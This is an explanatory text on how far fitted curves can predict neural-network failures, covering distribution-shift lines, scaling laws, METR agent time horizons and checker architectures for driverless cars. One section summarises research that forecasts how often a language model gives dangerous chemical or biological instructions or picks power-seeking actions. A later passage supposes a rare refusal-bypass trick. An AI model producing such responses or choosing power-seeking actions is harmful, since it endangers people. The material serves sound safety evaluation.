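Much of the drop in accuracy occurred because the new images were harder for people too. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) traced this to the small number of workers who judged each image. Suppose three-quarters of the images in the Flickr pool would each be selected by 60% of people, and the rest by 80%. If ten workers judge each image, some of the 60% images will get eight votes by luck, and these will make up about 55% of all images with exactly eight votes. The original ImageNet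 photographs came from a pool that had already been filtered, so those with eight votes were more often clear pictures.

Engstrom and colleagues repeated the measurement with 40 workers per image and found average selection frequencies of 85.2% for the old set and 80.7% for the new one. After they corrected for the bias, only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

The networks were therefore less brittle than they had first seemed. But this is also a warning to anyone writing a safety case, because a careful team trying to reproduce a test set made a harder one without realising it. The difficulty of a photograph has no unit, unlike the stress in a fatigue test, which the laboratory sets and reads off the machine. Selection frequency is only a rough measure of that difficulty.

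### Accuracy on the line

A straight line in percentages cannot hold everywhere. The one for CIFAR-10 has a slope of 1.69 and an offset of −72.7 points, so it gives zero accuracy for a model that used to score 43%, although random guessing would get 10%. Researchers avoid this by applying the probit transform, written Φ⁻¹, to both accuracies. It converts an accuracy into the number of standard deviations above the mean that has that share of a bell curve below it. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 97.7% becomes about 2. The transform stretches out the region near 100%, where a small gain in accuracy takes a lot of improvement. On this scale, the line is

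Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = a · Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + b

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested more than 3,000 models in *Accuracy on the Line*. For each change in conditions, they plotted each model's accuracy under the new conditions against its accuracy under the original ones. For many changes, the points fell almost exactly on a line.

An engineer can fit a and b to older models, then predict a new model's accuracy under the changed conditions from its ordinary test score alone. For simulated fog on CIFAR-10 images, *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) reports a slope of 0.834 and an intercept of −0.228. A model with 95% accuracy on clear images has a probit value of 1.645. Multiplying by 0.834 and subtracting 0.228 gives 1.144, which converts back to a predicted accuracy of 87.4% in fog. The same calculation predicts 95.7% for a model with 99% accuracy on clear images.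 The 99% model still makes fewer errors in fog, but fog multiplies its error rate by 4.3, compared with 2.5 for the 95% model.

The table uses the fits from Baek and colleagues, with a worked prediction for each. R² is the share of the variation between models that the line accounts for.

| Change in conditions | Slope | Intercept | R² | Predicted fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second new test set for CIFAR-10 | 0.768 | −0.287 | 0.999 | 95% to 84% |
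| New test set for ImageNet | 0.946 | −0.309 | 0.997 | 80% to 69% |
| Simulated fog on CIFAR-10 | 0.834 | −0.228 | 0.995 | 95% to 87% |
| Simulated snow on CIFAR-10 | 0.762 | −0.289 | 0.974 | 95% to 83% |
| Satellite images from later years | 0.952 | −0.163 | 0.998 | 60% to 53% |
| Tissue samples from another hospital | 0.373 | 0.046 | 0.263 | 95% to 75%, but unreliable |

Miller and colleagues changed the type of model, its settings, the length of training and the amount of training data, using as little as 1% of the CIFAR-10 images. On shifts such as new CIFAR-10 images and simulated fog, these changes only moved models along the line. Where a line holds, evidence about a network's average accuracy under that shift therefore applies quite well to a retrained version, although the two networks may make completely different individual errors.

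Training on a second, broader dataset can change the line relating in-distribution to out-of-distribution accuracy. When identifying animals in camera-trap photographs, networks that had first learned from ImageNet followed a different line from networks that had not. Miller and colleagues also tested two versions of CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on captioned images, and both were slightly above the usual line for CIFAR-10. It is harder to say which data are out-of-distribution for such models because their training images cover so much. A driving network built on a vision-language model would need its own line.

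Miller and colleagues cite studies that found similar linear trends outside image classification, in language processing, magnetic resonance imaging and 3D object detection, a task that driverless cars have to perform.

### A reason to expect a line

Elasticity theory gives engineers a reason to trust a crack-growth curve on a part they have not tested. Recht and colleagues suggested a simple model that could play a similar role here, though they warned against taking it as the true explanation. Every image has a difficulty, every network has a skill s, and the chance of a right answer depends on the gap between them. If difficulty follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the network's accuracy is

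Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1))

Accuracies on two test sets with different values of μ and σ then form an exact straight line on the probit scale. The slope is √(σ₁² + 1)/√(σ₂² + 1), so a slope below 1 means that difficulty is more spread out in the new set. If σ was 1 for the clear images, the fog line above corresponds to a spread of 1.37 and an average difficulty 0.39 higher. The only way to measure these values is to run networks on the images, so the model can't predict the line in advance.

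Miller and colleagues also modeled the images themselves. Each of two classes is a round cloud of points in d-dimensional space, and a classifier divides the space with a flat boundary. The shift scales the distance between the clouds by α and their spread by γ, and moves both clouds a distance β in a random direction. They prove that the accuracies then lie close to a line with slope α/γ. The random move has little effect because, when d is large, a random direction is almost certain to be nearly parallel to any boundary chosen beforehand.

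If the push is as large as the spread of the shifted clouds and there are 150,000 dimensions, about the number of values in a small colour image, it moves a classifier off the line by no more than 0.007 probit units with 95% probability. An adversary who knows the classifier could aim a push of the same size straight at its boundary and move it by a full probit unit, enough to lower a model's accuracy from 95% to 74%. Much the same arithmetic is behind adversarial examples.

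The theory also predicts that if the clouds are stretched in some directions, as real image data are, adding noise that is equal in all directions should break the line, while adding noise stretched in the same way as the data should preserve it. Miller and colleagues tried both on CIFAR-10 and found an R² of 0.44 for the equal noise and 0.93 for the matched noise. This is a real success for such a simple model, but the model does not explain why simulated fog produces a good line, and it gives no way to calculate the slope for a city where the car has never been.

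### Doing better than the line

A network may do well in new conditions because it is more accurate overall, rather than because it handles change better. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) separates these explanations with a measure called effective robustness, which is a network's accuracy in the new conditions minus the accuracy predicted from its original test score. A network that scores 80% on ImageNet is predicted to score about 69% on the new test set. If it scores 71%, its effective robustness is 2 points.

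"Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification" evaluated 204 ImageNet models, 86 of which used a technique meant to make them more robust. On new, unaltered photographs, most of these techniques did not raise accuracy above what a model's score on the standard test set would predict. Training on larger and more varied data helped most, but not consistently. Among the more accurate models, the largest gains listed are 1.1 to 2.1 percentage points. One network trained on a Google collection of 300 million images was 1.1 points above its predicted accuracy, while another trained on the same collection was 0.23 points below.

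Effective robustness can be misleading when a technique also lowers the network's accuracy. Networks trained to resist adversarial examples scored an average of 6.7 points above the line on a test that takes the worst of several neighbouring video frames. But for one common design, the training lowered accuracy on those frames by an average of 8.5 points. The networks' accuracy fell less than the line predicted only because it was much lower to begin with.

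ImageNet-A consists of photographs that a ResNet-50 network got wrong. Networks weaker than ResNet-50 score close to chance on it, while scores rise steeply among stronger ones. A carmaker could see a similar jump if it tested a new detector on the cases its old detector missed. Some of the improvement would come from how it chose the images, and the test would leave out people the old detector found but the new one misses.

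### Predicting the drop without labels

Fitting a line normally takes labelled images from the new conditions, and labels are expensive. Baek and colleagues instead measured how often pairs of networks gave the same answer, right or wrong, which requires no labels. When they plotted each pair's agreement on the old data against its agreement on the new data, the points also fell on a line. For neural networks, this line had nearly the same slope and intercept as the one for accuracy.

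A company moving to a new city could therefore record video there, run several networks on it, and fit a line to their agreement. It could then use that line to predict each network's accuracy in the new city from its ordinary test accuracy. For simulated fog, the agreement line has a slope of 0.870 and an intercept of −0.239. It predicts 88.3% accuracy for the network with 95% accuracy on clear images, about one percentage point above the prediction from labelled data. Instead of training many separate networks, the company could use copies saved at different stages of one training run, though these work slightly less well.

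A refined version of the method had an average error of 1.5 points or less on most of the shifts where agreement followed a line. The largest error among these shifts was 3.9 points, on the second new test set for CIFAR-10. On that set, the agreement line gives an accuracy of 87.6% for the 95% network, compared with 83.6% from the line based on labelled data.

The method lets an engineer check whether the agreement points form a line before trusting the result. They did not form a line for the tissue samples from another hospital, where the average error was 5.5 percentage points.

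Agreement between networks can be misleading evidence of accuracy because they may all make the same error. If every network overlooks people in wheelchairs, for example, they agree perfectly about those images. Comparing networks can reveal mistakes that vary from one to another, but not this kind of common-cause failure. Recht and colleagues noticed that the networks they tested on CIFAR-10 shared many errors.

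### Fog in measured doses

Corruption benchmarks such as ImageNet-C apply noise, blur, simulated weather and other damage to ordinary test photographs at five levels of severity. Plotting accuracy against severity gives the closest thing to an S-N curve for images. Baek and colleagues tested their label-free method of predicting accuracy on one network, using every type and level of damage in CIFAR-10-C, the version for small images. The predictions closely tracked the measured accuracies, with an R² of 0.974.

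In ImageNet-C, "level 3 fog" is a software setting with no physical unit. The program adds a hazy pattern to the photograph without accounting for how far away objects are. In real fog, the contrast of an object at distance d falls roughly as e^(−3d/V), where V is the visibility. When visibility is 100 metres, a pedestrian 25 metres away keeps 47% of their contrast and one 50 metres away keeps only 22%. An engineer could measure a detector's miss rate at a series of contrasts and plot the results against this physical quantity, much like an S-N curve. The curve would apply to only one version of one detector, and it would leave out other effects that come with fog, such as a wet lens or headlight glare.

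Taori and colleagues found that, across the 204 models they tested, robustness to corruptions and other synthetic alterations predicted robustness to new, unaltered photographs weakly at best. Special training made some networks much better on altered images but no better on natural ones. A carmaker that trains its detector on simulated fog should therefore expect it to do better in simulated fog, but would have to test it in real fog to learn whether it had improved there too.

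### When a better score is no guide

The clearest natural exception to the line is Camelyon17, a dataset used to test whether networks can detect tumour cells in small patches of breast-cancer tissue. The new data come from a hospital that supplied no training images, and hospitals stain and scan their samples differently. Miller and colleagues found that networks with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95% at the new one. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the scatter. A carmaker that fits a new type of camera makes a similar change, and the old test score might be a poor guide to accuracy with the new camera.

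In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), Sanyal, Hu and colleagues produced cases where networks with higher in-distribution accuracy did worse out of distribution. In one experiment, they labelled handwritten digits as below 5 or not, and coloured them so that the colour partly indicated the label. They then made some of the labels wrong and trained networks until they reproduced every label, including the wrong ones. Networks that were more accurate in distribution were also more accurate out of distribution when few labels were wrong, but less accurate out of distribution when many were.

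They found the same reversal in satellite images after training more than 400 networks on data in which the type of site was linked to the region. When they removed the wrong labels, the usual positive relationship returned. It also returned, though less strongly, when they kept the wrong labels but the networks had not memorised all of them.

Wrong labels in the training data can make accuracy fall when conditions change. If a picture of a 3 is labelled "5 or above", a network cannot learn that label from the shape of the digit, so it has to memorise the example from irrelevant details, which Sanyal and colleagues call nuisance features. Relying slightly on many such details does little harm while conditions stay the same. But if a change in conditions shifts many of them in directions that favour the wrong answer, the small effects add up, as they do in an adversarial example. With enough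 nuisance features, the wrong answer becomes nearly certain.

More training data can make accuracy fall further when conditions change, because the number of wrong labels to memorise grows with the dataset. In a simulation with one useful feature, 299 irrelevant ones and 20% wrong labels, adding data kept raising in-distribution accuracy while out-of-distribution accuracy fell. A developer who tested only on in-distribution data would miss this decline.

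These experiments used deliberately harsh conditions. The satellite experiment used a label-noise probability of 0.5, and a carmaker's labels are presumably far cleaner. The effect also depended on a misleading clue in the training data, such as the colour of the digits. But such clues are common in real datasets, and labellers make mistakes. Early stopping weakened the effect, so developers have at least one easy precaution.

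### From per cents to one in 10,000

When a shift is known to follow one of these lines, the network with the best ordinary test score is usually the best choice for the new conditions. A company can also use the agreement method to predict that its detector will do badly in a new city before it removes the human drivers there. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that evaluators should find out where a model works and where it fails, instead of only giving it a single score. Engineers need similar information to define an operational design domain.

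A line relating accuracy before and after a distribution shift is not enough for a failure model, because engineers have to fit a new line for each shift, using images from the conditions they want to predict. Nobody has a quantity that characterizes these shifts as ΔK, the stress intensity range, characterizes the loading on a crack. Miller and colleagues think it reasonable to expect a line when similar shifts have produced one, but they do not claim to know its slope in advance.

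Accuracy also counts every error equally, no matter how dangerous it is. The satellite benchmark is a little better because it scores each model on the region of the world where it performs worst, and the linear trend still holds for that score. A carmaker could do the same with groups such as children or wheelchair users if it had enough images of each.

The line's most serious limitation is its imprecision. Miller and colleagues conjecture that for the best-behaved shifts, it predicts accuracy to within one percentage point. The pedestrian detector in the parking example was allowed to miss at most 1 pedestrian in 10,000, or 0.01%, so an uncertainty of one percentage point is a hundred times the allowed miss rate.

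Extending the fog line to an error rate of 1 in 10,000 in clear conditions gives a predicted rate of about 1 in 500 in fog, twenty times worse. If the slope is off by up to 0.05 in either direction, the predicted rate could be anywhere from 1 in 280 to 1 in 900. The same change in slope moves the prediction for a network with 95% accuracy by less than two percentage points. The best CIFAR-10 model that Recht and colleagues tested made 160 errors per 10,000 images, so there were no networks near 1 in 10,000 to show whether the line stays straight that far.

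## Extrapolating to rare failures from fitted curves

Extending the accuracy line to an error rate of 1 in 10,000 goes far beyond its data. Engineers take a similar risk when they extend an S-N curve to untested lifetimes. Researchers have fitted other curves that might extend to rare failures. These relate a network's average error to its size, a language model's worst response to the number of questions people ask it, and an AI agent's success to the length of its task.

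### Scaling laws and average loss

A neural scaling law is a fitted curve for how a network's loss falls as developers add weights, training data or computing power. The usual form is

L(x) = E + A · x^(−α)

where x is the amount of the resource and E is the loss that remains however much they add. Developers find E, A and α by fitting the curve to small training runs, then use it to predict the loss of a large network before paying to train it. If α is 0.1, ten times as much of the resource removes about 21% of the loss above E, and removing half of it takes 1,024 times as much.

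Driving models seem to follow similar curves. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) studies networks that predict how other road users will move and plan the car's own path. Larger networks also did better in closed-loop tests, where the car acts on its own plan and must respond to the results. As available computation grows, the best way to use it is to increase the number of weights 1.5 times as fast as the amount of data. If the computation needed is proportional to weights times data, a hundred times more computation would allow about 16 times the weights and 6 times the data.

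These laws predict an average over all the data, and rare failures barely affect an average. Suppose one image in 10,000 shows a wheelchair user, and a larger network cuts the overall error rate from 2% to 1.5%. If its error rate on wheelchair users rose from 10% to 100%, this would add only 0.009 percentage points to the overall rate, so the network could still lie on the fitted curve.

### Forecasting a language model's worst response

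A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, usually picks each word at random according to probabilities it has calculated. The same request for dangerous instructions, sent 10,000 times, can therefore produce 9,999 refusals and one harmful answer. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, used this randomness to get more information from a small test.

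For each query in the test, they estimate the elicitation probability p, the chance that a single response shows the unwanted behaviour. Even if every response in an ordinary test was harmless, these probabilities show which queries came closest to causing harm. The researchers then convert each one into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

which rises with p. Extreme value theory gives a reason to expect that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in a straight line. This is equivalent to setting the shape ξ to zero in the formula for traffic near misses. The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it to the score that only one query in n should exceed, where n is the number of queries after release.

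On this line, every tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln p by the same factor. Suppose p is one in a million for the worst query in 100 and one in 10,000 for the worst in 1,000. Then −ln p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. Two more tenfold increases bring it to 4.1, so the worst of 100,000 queries should produce a harmful response about once in 60 attempts. But if the second measurement had been three in 10,000, a difference that small samples can easily produce, the forecast would have been once in 16 attempts.

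Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The researchers fitted the line to 100, 500 or 1,000 of them, then forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 others. In most experiments, they used one fixed sentence as the harmful response, because they could calculate its exact probability without generating any text. They also wrote 100,000 sets of instructions for a Claude model in different jobs, and looked for any that led it to choose harmful actions, such as seeking power, in multiple-choice questions.

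The table gives the average forecast errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten. The comparison method fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest p for a dangerous substance | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries with p above a set threshold | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
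| Chance of at least one harmful response, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Share of job instructions that lead to a harmful choice | 1.05 | 4.10 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50, but 72% of the forecasts of the highest p were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 3,000. The line underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. Underestimates matter because they could persuade a developer to release an unsafe model.

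In a smaller experiment that came closer to real use, the researchers generated at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 queries and counted those that contained a telltale keyword. The average error in the highest p was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, but these probabilities were much larger, which leaves less room for error on a logarithmic scale.

The longest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many queries as the test, but popular models answer billions of queries a day. In the example above, extending the line to a billion queries puts the worst query's success rate at 45%. Jones and colleagues found it too expensive to generate enough queries to check forecasts on that scale.

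A pedestrian detector normally gives the same output for the same image, so engineers cannot measure p by repeating the test. They could instead use the gap between the detector's score and its threshold, but this gap, like near misses in traffic, would be little help with people the detector completely fails to detect.

### A half-life for AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, for example by writing a program, running it and correcting its errors. METR, a research organisation in Berkeley, introduced a way to measure such agents in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, runs agents on the same tasks, and fits a curve of the agent's success rate against the human time t:

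P(t) = 1/[1 + (t/h)^β]

Here h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent's fitted success rate is 50%. The 80% horizon, defined the same way, is h/4^(1/β). Task length is the time a human takes, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes.

The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve with only one number to fit. If the agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of human time, its success rate is

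P(t) = 2^(−t/h)

This is the constant failure rate that engineers use for electronic parts, with h as the half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. One possible explanation is that a long task is a chain of subtasks, and agents seldom recover from failing one. If the curve held, a developer could measure the 50% horizon and use it to calculate the reliability at any other length.

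If the hazard rate is constant, the 80% horizon is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32, of the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, which implies an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. The measured value was 15 minutes, which is close enough given the noise in the data.

A constant hazard fits Claude Opus 4.5 much worse. The model's 50% horizon on METR's original suite was 4 hours 49 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. A constant hazard would imply an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but the measured value was 27 minutes. The 50% figure is very uncertain. METR (2026), in a note on the limits of time horizons, put the lower end of its 95% interval at 1 hour 49 minutes, but even that would imply an 80% horizon of 35 minutes.

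### What the fit contributes to the gap

Part of the gap comes from how METR fitted the curve. Until March 2026, its program mistakenly penalised steep curves. The penalty lowered 80% horizons and raised the 50% horizons of the strongest agents (METR, 2026). Correcting the mistake cut recent 50% horizons by up to 20%.

The curve is also very sensitive to failures on easy tasks. A steep curve predicts almost 100% success for a strong agent on tasks of a minute or two, so a few failures there make the whole fitted curve shallower. METR showed this with Claude Opus 4.6 by counting all its results on tasks under 15 minutes as successes. This change lowered the 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9 but almost doubled the 80% horizon, to over two hours. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon rose from about 0.10 to more than 0.22.

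Errors in the human times have a similar effect. METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts are within a factor of about three of a task's true length. These errors tend to lower 80% horizons and to raise 50% horizons for agents near the limit of the suite.

In *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), Ruiqi Zhao refitted METR's public data with a different procedure, using only tasks that an agent had attempted at least twice. The 80% horizons for Claude Opus 4.5 in the table are calculated from Zhao's fitted slopes.

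| Fit and suite | 50% horizon | 80% horizon under a constant hazard | 80% horizon on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, original suite | 289 minutes | 93 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Zhao, original suite | 132 minutes | 42 minutes | 33 minutes |
| Zhao, larger 2026 suite | 294 minutes | 95 minutes | 52 minutes |

On the original suite, the constant-hazard prediction is 3.4 times the fitted value in METR's analysis but only 1.3 times in Zhao's. On the larger suite, it is 1.8 times the fitted value. Much of the misfit therefore seems to depend on the choice of fit and tasks, although some remains.

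### Easy and hard tasks of the same length

Tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for an agent. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 20 minutes on half the tasks and 10 hours on the other half. Across all the tasks, its 50% horizon is 73 minutes and its 80% horizon is 14 minutes, a ratio of 0.19. The agent has a constant hazard in every task, but the hazard of the combined curve is not constant, because the hard tasks cause most of the early failures.

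In METR's results, a model's chance of success varies a lot between tasks of similar length. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its 50% horizon, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt were a coin toss, six attempts at a task would all have the same outcome only 3% of the time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that, across 26 AI models, 83% of the sets of repeated runs had the same outcome on every run, whereas a standard fit predicted about 60%.

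Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he cites an analysis by Gus Hamilton that fitted a Weibull curve, a common model of lifetimes with a shape parameter k. The hazard is constant when k is 1 and declines over time when k is lower. Hamilton found values of about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. With k = 0.6, the 80% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 should be about 44 minutes, which is closer to 27 minutes than the constant-hazard estimate was.

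A declining hazard in the combined data does not show that agents become more reliable as they work, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern. Zhao proves that METR's curve is compatible with a constant or even a rising hazard within each task whenever β is 1 or less, so more data of the same kind would not distinguish between the two explanations.

Repeated runs might show whether the hazard is constant within each task. If it is, an agent is as likely to succeed twice at a one-hour task as to succeed once at a two-hour task of the same difficulty. Requiring two successes should therefore halve the 50% horizon, provided the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. For Claude Opus 4.5 on the original suite, Zhao's estimate implies that requiring two successes shortens the horizon by a factor of only 1.35, with a 95% interval of about 1.1 to 1.7. This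 suggests that the hazard rises during a task, or that the difficulty of tasks for the agent grows faster than the time people need.

The evidence for a rising hazard is weak. Zhao's analysis is a single-author preprint, and it assumes that repeated runs are independent, which the data cannot confirm. When Zhao used only the tasks in the larger suite that had measured human times, none of the ten strongest agents showed a clear departure from a constant hazard.

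### Where fitted curves break down

Curves that agree near the middle of the data can give very different estimates at high reliability. For Claude Opus 4.5, a constant hazard with METR's published 50% horizon gives a 99% horizon of about four minutes. The type of curve METR fits, drawn through the published 50% and 80% horizons, gives seven seconds, and a Weibull curve through the same two points gives 2.5 seconds. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

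Long horizons are also hard to estimate. METR's larger suite has 228 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and METR now warns that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable. Leaving out the publicly available tasks lowers the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to just over 7, almost entirely because of a handful of machine-learning research tasks. Forecasts for future agents are even more uncertain. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* compares four growth curves that fit the existing data equally well. Steady exponential growth gives a 95% interval of mid-2031 to late 2033 for the date when the 50% horizon reaches 125 years, while a curve with accelerating growth gives mid-2028 to early 2032.

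The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then rises steeply. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They see no reason to assume that the relationship between time and difficulty will stay the same for tasks longer than those in the suite. It already varies by type of work, since METR measured horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on visual computer-use tasks.

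Behaviour can change abruptly between versions too. Claude Opus 4.5 failed every attempt at a METR task that involves training a small chatbot, and Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded every time. Gradual improvement can cause such a jump. If a task takes 20 correct steps in a row, raising the success rate per step from 80% to 98% raises the overall success rate from 1% to 67%. A developer who plotted only completed tasks would have little warning of such a jump, whether the task was useful or harmful.

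The main danger for Jones and colleagues' method is a change in what people ask. They tested it only on larger numbers of the same kinds of queries. Suppose a new trick for getting past a model's refusals appears in one query in a million and works half the time. A test with 1,000 queries would almost certainly not include it, so the ten highest scores would all come from ordinary queries. At a billion queries a day, the trick would produce about 500 harmful responses daily.

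Before relying on a fitted curve, a user should know whether future inputs will come from the same source as the test data, and how much other well-fitting curves differ at the required reliability. A record of past forecasts, such as the one Jones and colleagues provide, is more useful than a close fit because it shows how wrong the method tends to be outside the data. If their method predicts a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 for the worst of 90,000 queries, a developer should report a range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, and add that more than a quarter of earlier forecasts were off by more than a factor of ten.

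## Limiting the damage of failures that cannot be predicted

Developers who cannot predict how often a network will fail can still limit the harm each failure does by surrounding the network with parts simple enough to analyse. Aircraft makers already do this with complex conventional software. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of the Boeing 777, which runs a complex main flight controller alongside a second one based on the control laws of the older 747. The second controller keeps the aircraft within the limits of the earlier, simpler design.

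The approach suits driverless cars because most of their problems do not come from broken parts. *The Safety Shell* (Hanselaar, Silvas and colleagues, 2023) cites an analysis of test-drive disengagements that attributed 14% to faults and 69% to functional insufficiencies.

### Doer, checker and fallback

The doer is the main driving system, including all its neural networks. It repeatedly proposes a trajectory, which is a path and speed for the next few seconds. The checker tests the trajectory against safety rules and passes it on to the steering and brakes or rejects it. If the checker rejects it, the fallback takes over, usually by braking to a stop. The doer can fail in any way without causing a crash, as long as the checker catches the failure in time and the fallback works.

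The Simplex architecture, a general form of this design, defines "in time" exactly. Engineers work out the recovery region, the set of states from which the fallback can always bring the car to safety, and the car switches to the fallback at the edge of that region. For example, if the fallback starts braking after 0.3 seconds and then slows the car at 6 m/s², the car needs 23 metres to stop from 15 m/s (54 km/h). The checker must therefore reject any plan that would bring the car within 23 metres of a stationary obstacle at that speed.

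Salako and Muhammad illustrate a checker's false alarms and misses with an invented log. The checker intervenes unnecessarily when an object is 22.4 metres ahead, and two decisions later, at 20.9 metres, it allows a plan it should have stopped. False alarms are hard to count because braking changes what happens next, so engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened if the car had carried on. False alarms can also be dangerous. Hanselaar and colleagues point out that a car stopped in the fast lane of a motorway is not in a safe state.

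The designs in their survey differ mainly in where the checker gets its picture of the road.

| Design | What the checker can catch | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The checker uses the doer's own perception | Unsafe plans around objects that the doer has detected | It cannot catch an object that the doer missed |
| The checker has a separate, simpler perception system | Also objects that only the doer missed | Ghost objects cause needless emergency stops |
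| The checker also compares the two perception systems | Disagreements that are not yet dangerous | Many harmless differences stop the car |
| The doer may use only space that both systems report as free | Much the same errors as a separate system, with fewer needless stops | Engineers may end up developing the two systems together, which could give them the same blind spots |

### A following distance with a proof

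Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of five rules that a checker can apply. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed it at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology, and described it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). The rules are meant to ensure that a car never causes a crash and can cope with reasonable mistakes by others. They do not guarantee that the car will never be in a crash, since a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway cannot stop its neighbours from hitting it. The rules include not cutting in recklessly and taking care where visibility is limited.

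The first rule, not to hit the car in front, becomes a minimum following distance:

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. In the worst case, the rear car accelerates at rate a throughout its response time and then brakes at only b, while the front car brakes at B, the hardest braking the rule allows for. The first three terms give the rear car's stopping distance, and the last gives the front car's. If the result is negative, d is zero.

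If both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s², then d = 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 ≈ 40 metres, or about two seconds of driving.

A short proof shows that this prevents rear-end collisions. Before any collision, the gap must become shorter than d. At that moment the rear car must begin the response that the formula assumes, and d is long enough for it either to restore a safe gap or to stop without touching the car in front. The next dangerous moment therefore also starts from a safe gap, so the same argument applies. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives formal proofs for cars driving in the same direction and for cars driving towards each other.

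The guarantee depends on the assumed values. If the front car can actually brake at 10 m/s², the distance is 5 metres too short, and the rear car could hit it at about 23 km/h. Assuming the front car might stop instantly would remove this risk, but it would increase the distance to 65 metres and hold up traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose the values. IEEE standard 2846, amended in 2025, defines a minimum set of assumptions that developers of such safety models must consider.

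The proof also assumes that the positions and speeds of other cars are correct. If the perception system places the car ahead 10 metres further away than it is, the checker will treat a 30-metre gap as 40 metres. If the system misses the car, the checker cannot calculate the distance to it.

### Two channels and their shared causes

Designers often try to make perception more reliable by using two separate channels, for example cameras in one and radar with lidar in the other. Weast (2020), writing for Intel, Mobileye's parent company, makes the numerical case for this design in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*. Suppose each channel has a dangerous failure once in 10,000 hours. If the channels fail independently, the probability that both fail in the same hour is 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸, or once in 100 million hours. Weast estimates that a hundred cars could demonstrate the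 rate for one channel in a few months. He describes the two-channel system as 10,000 times safer than a human driver, although his figure of 50,000 hours between injury crashes for human drivers makes it 2,000 times.

Now suppose that 5% of each channel's failures have a cause that also defeats the other channel, such as thick spray from a lorry. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Both channels then fail together at a rate of 0.05 × 10⁻⁴, or 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is once in 200,000 hours. This is 500 times the rate found by multiplying the two channels' failure rates. Independent failures add only about 9 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. If engineers made each channel ten times more reliable but the shared fraction stayed at 5%, the joint rate would improve only tenfold, instead of the hundredfold expected if all failures were independent.

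If each channel fails once per 10,000 hours, no more than one failure in 10,000 can have a shared cause if the rate of shared failures is to stay below 10⁻⁸ per hour. Showing this with 95% confidence would require about 30,000 failures of one channel without a joint failure, which would take 300 million hours to collect. Testing the complete system for a rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour takes just as long, so splitting it into two channels saves no testing unless the engineers have other evidence that the channels fail independently.

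*The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) describes how testers could underestimate the probability of joint failures. In its example, three versions of a program each fail once in 10,000 hours, and joint failures occur once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would most likely show no joint failure. Testers who then assumed that the versions fail independently would calculate a failure probability of 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, when the true figure is about 10⁻⁵.

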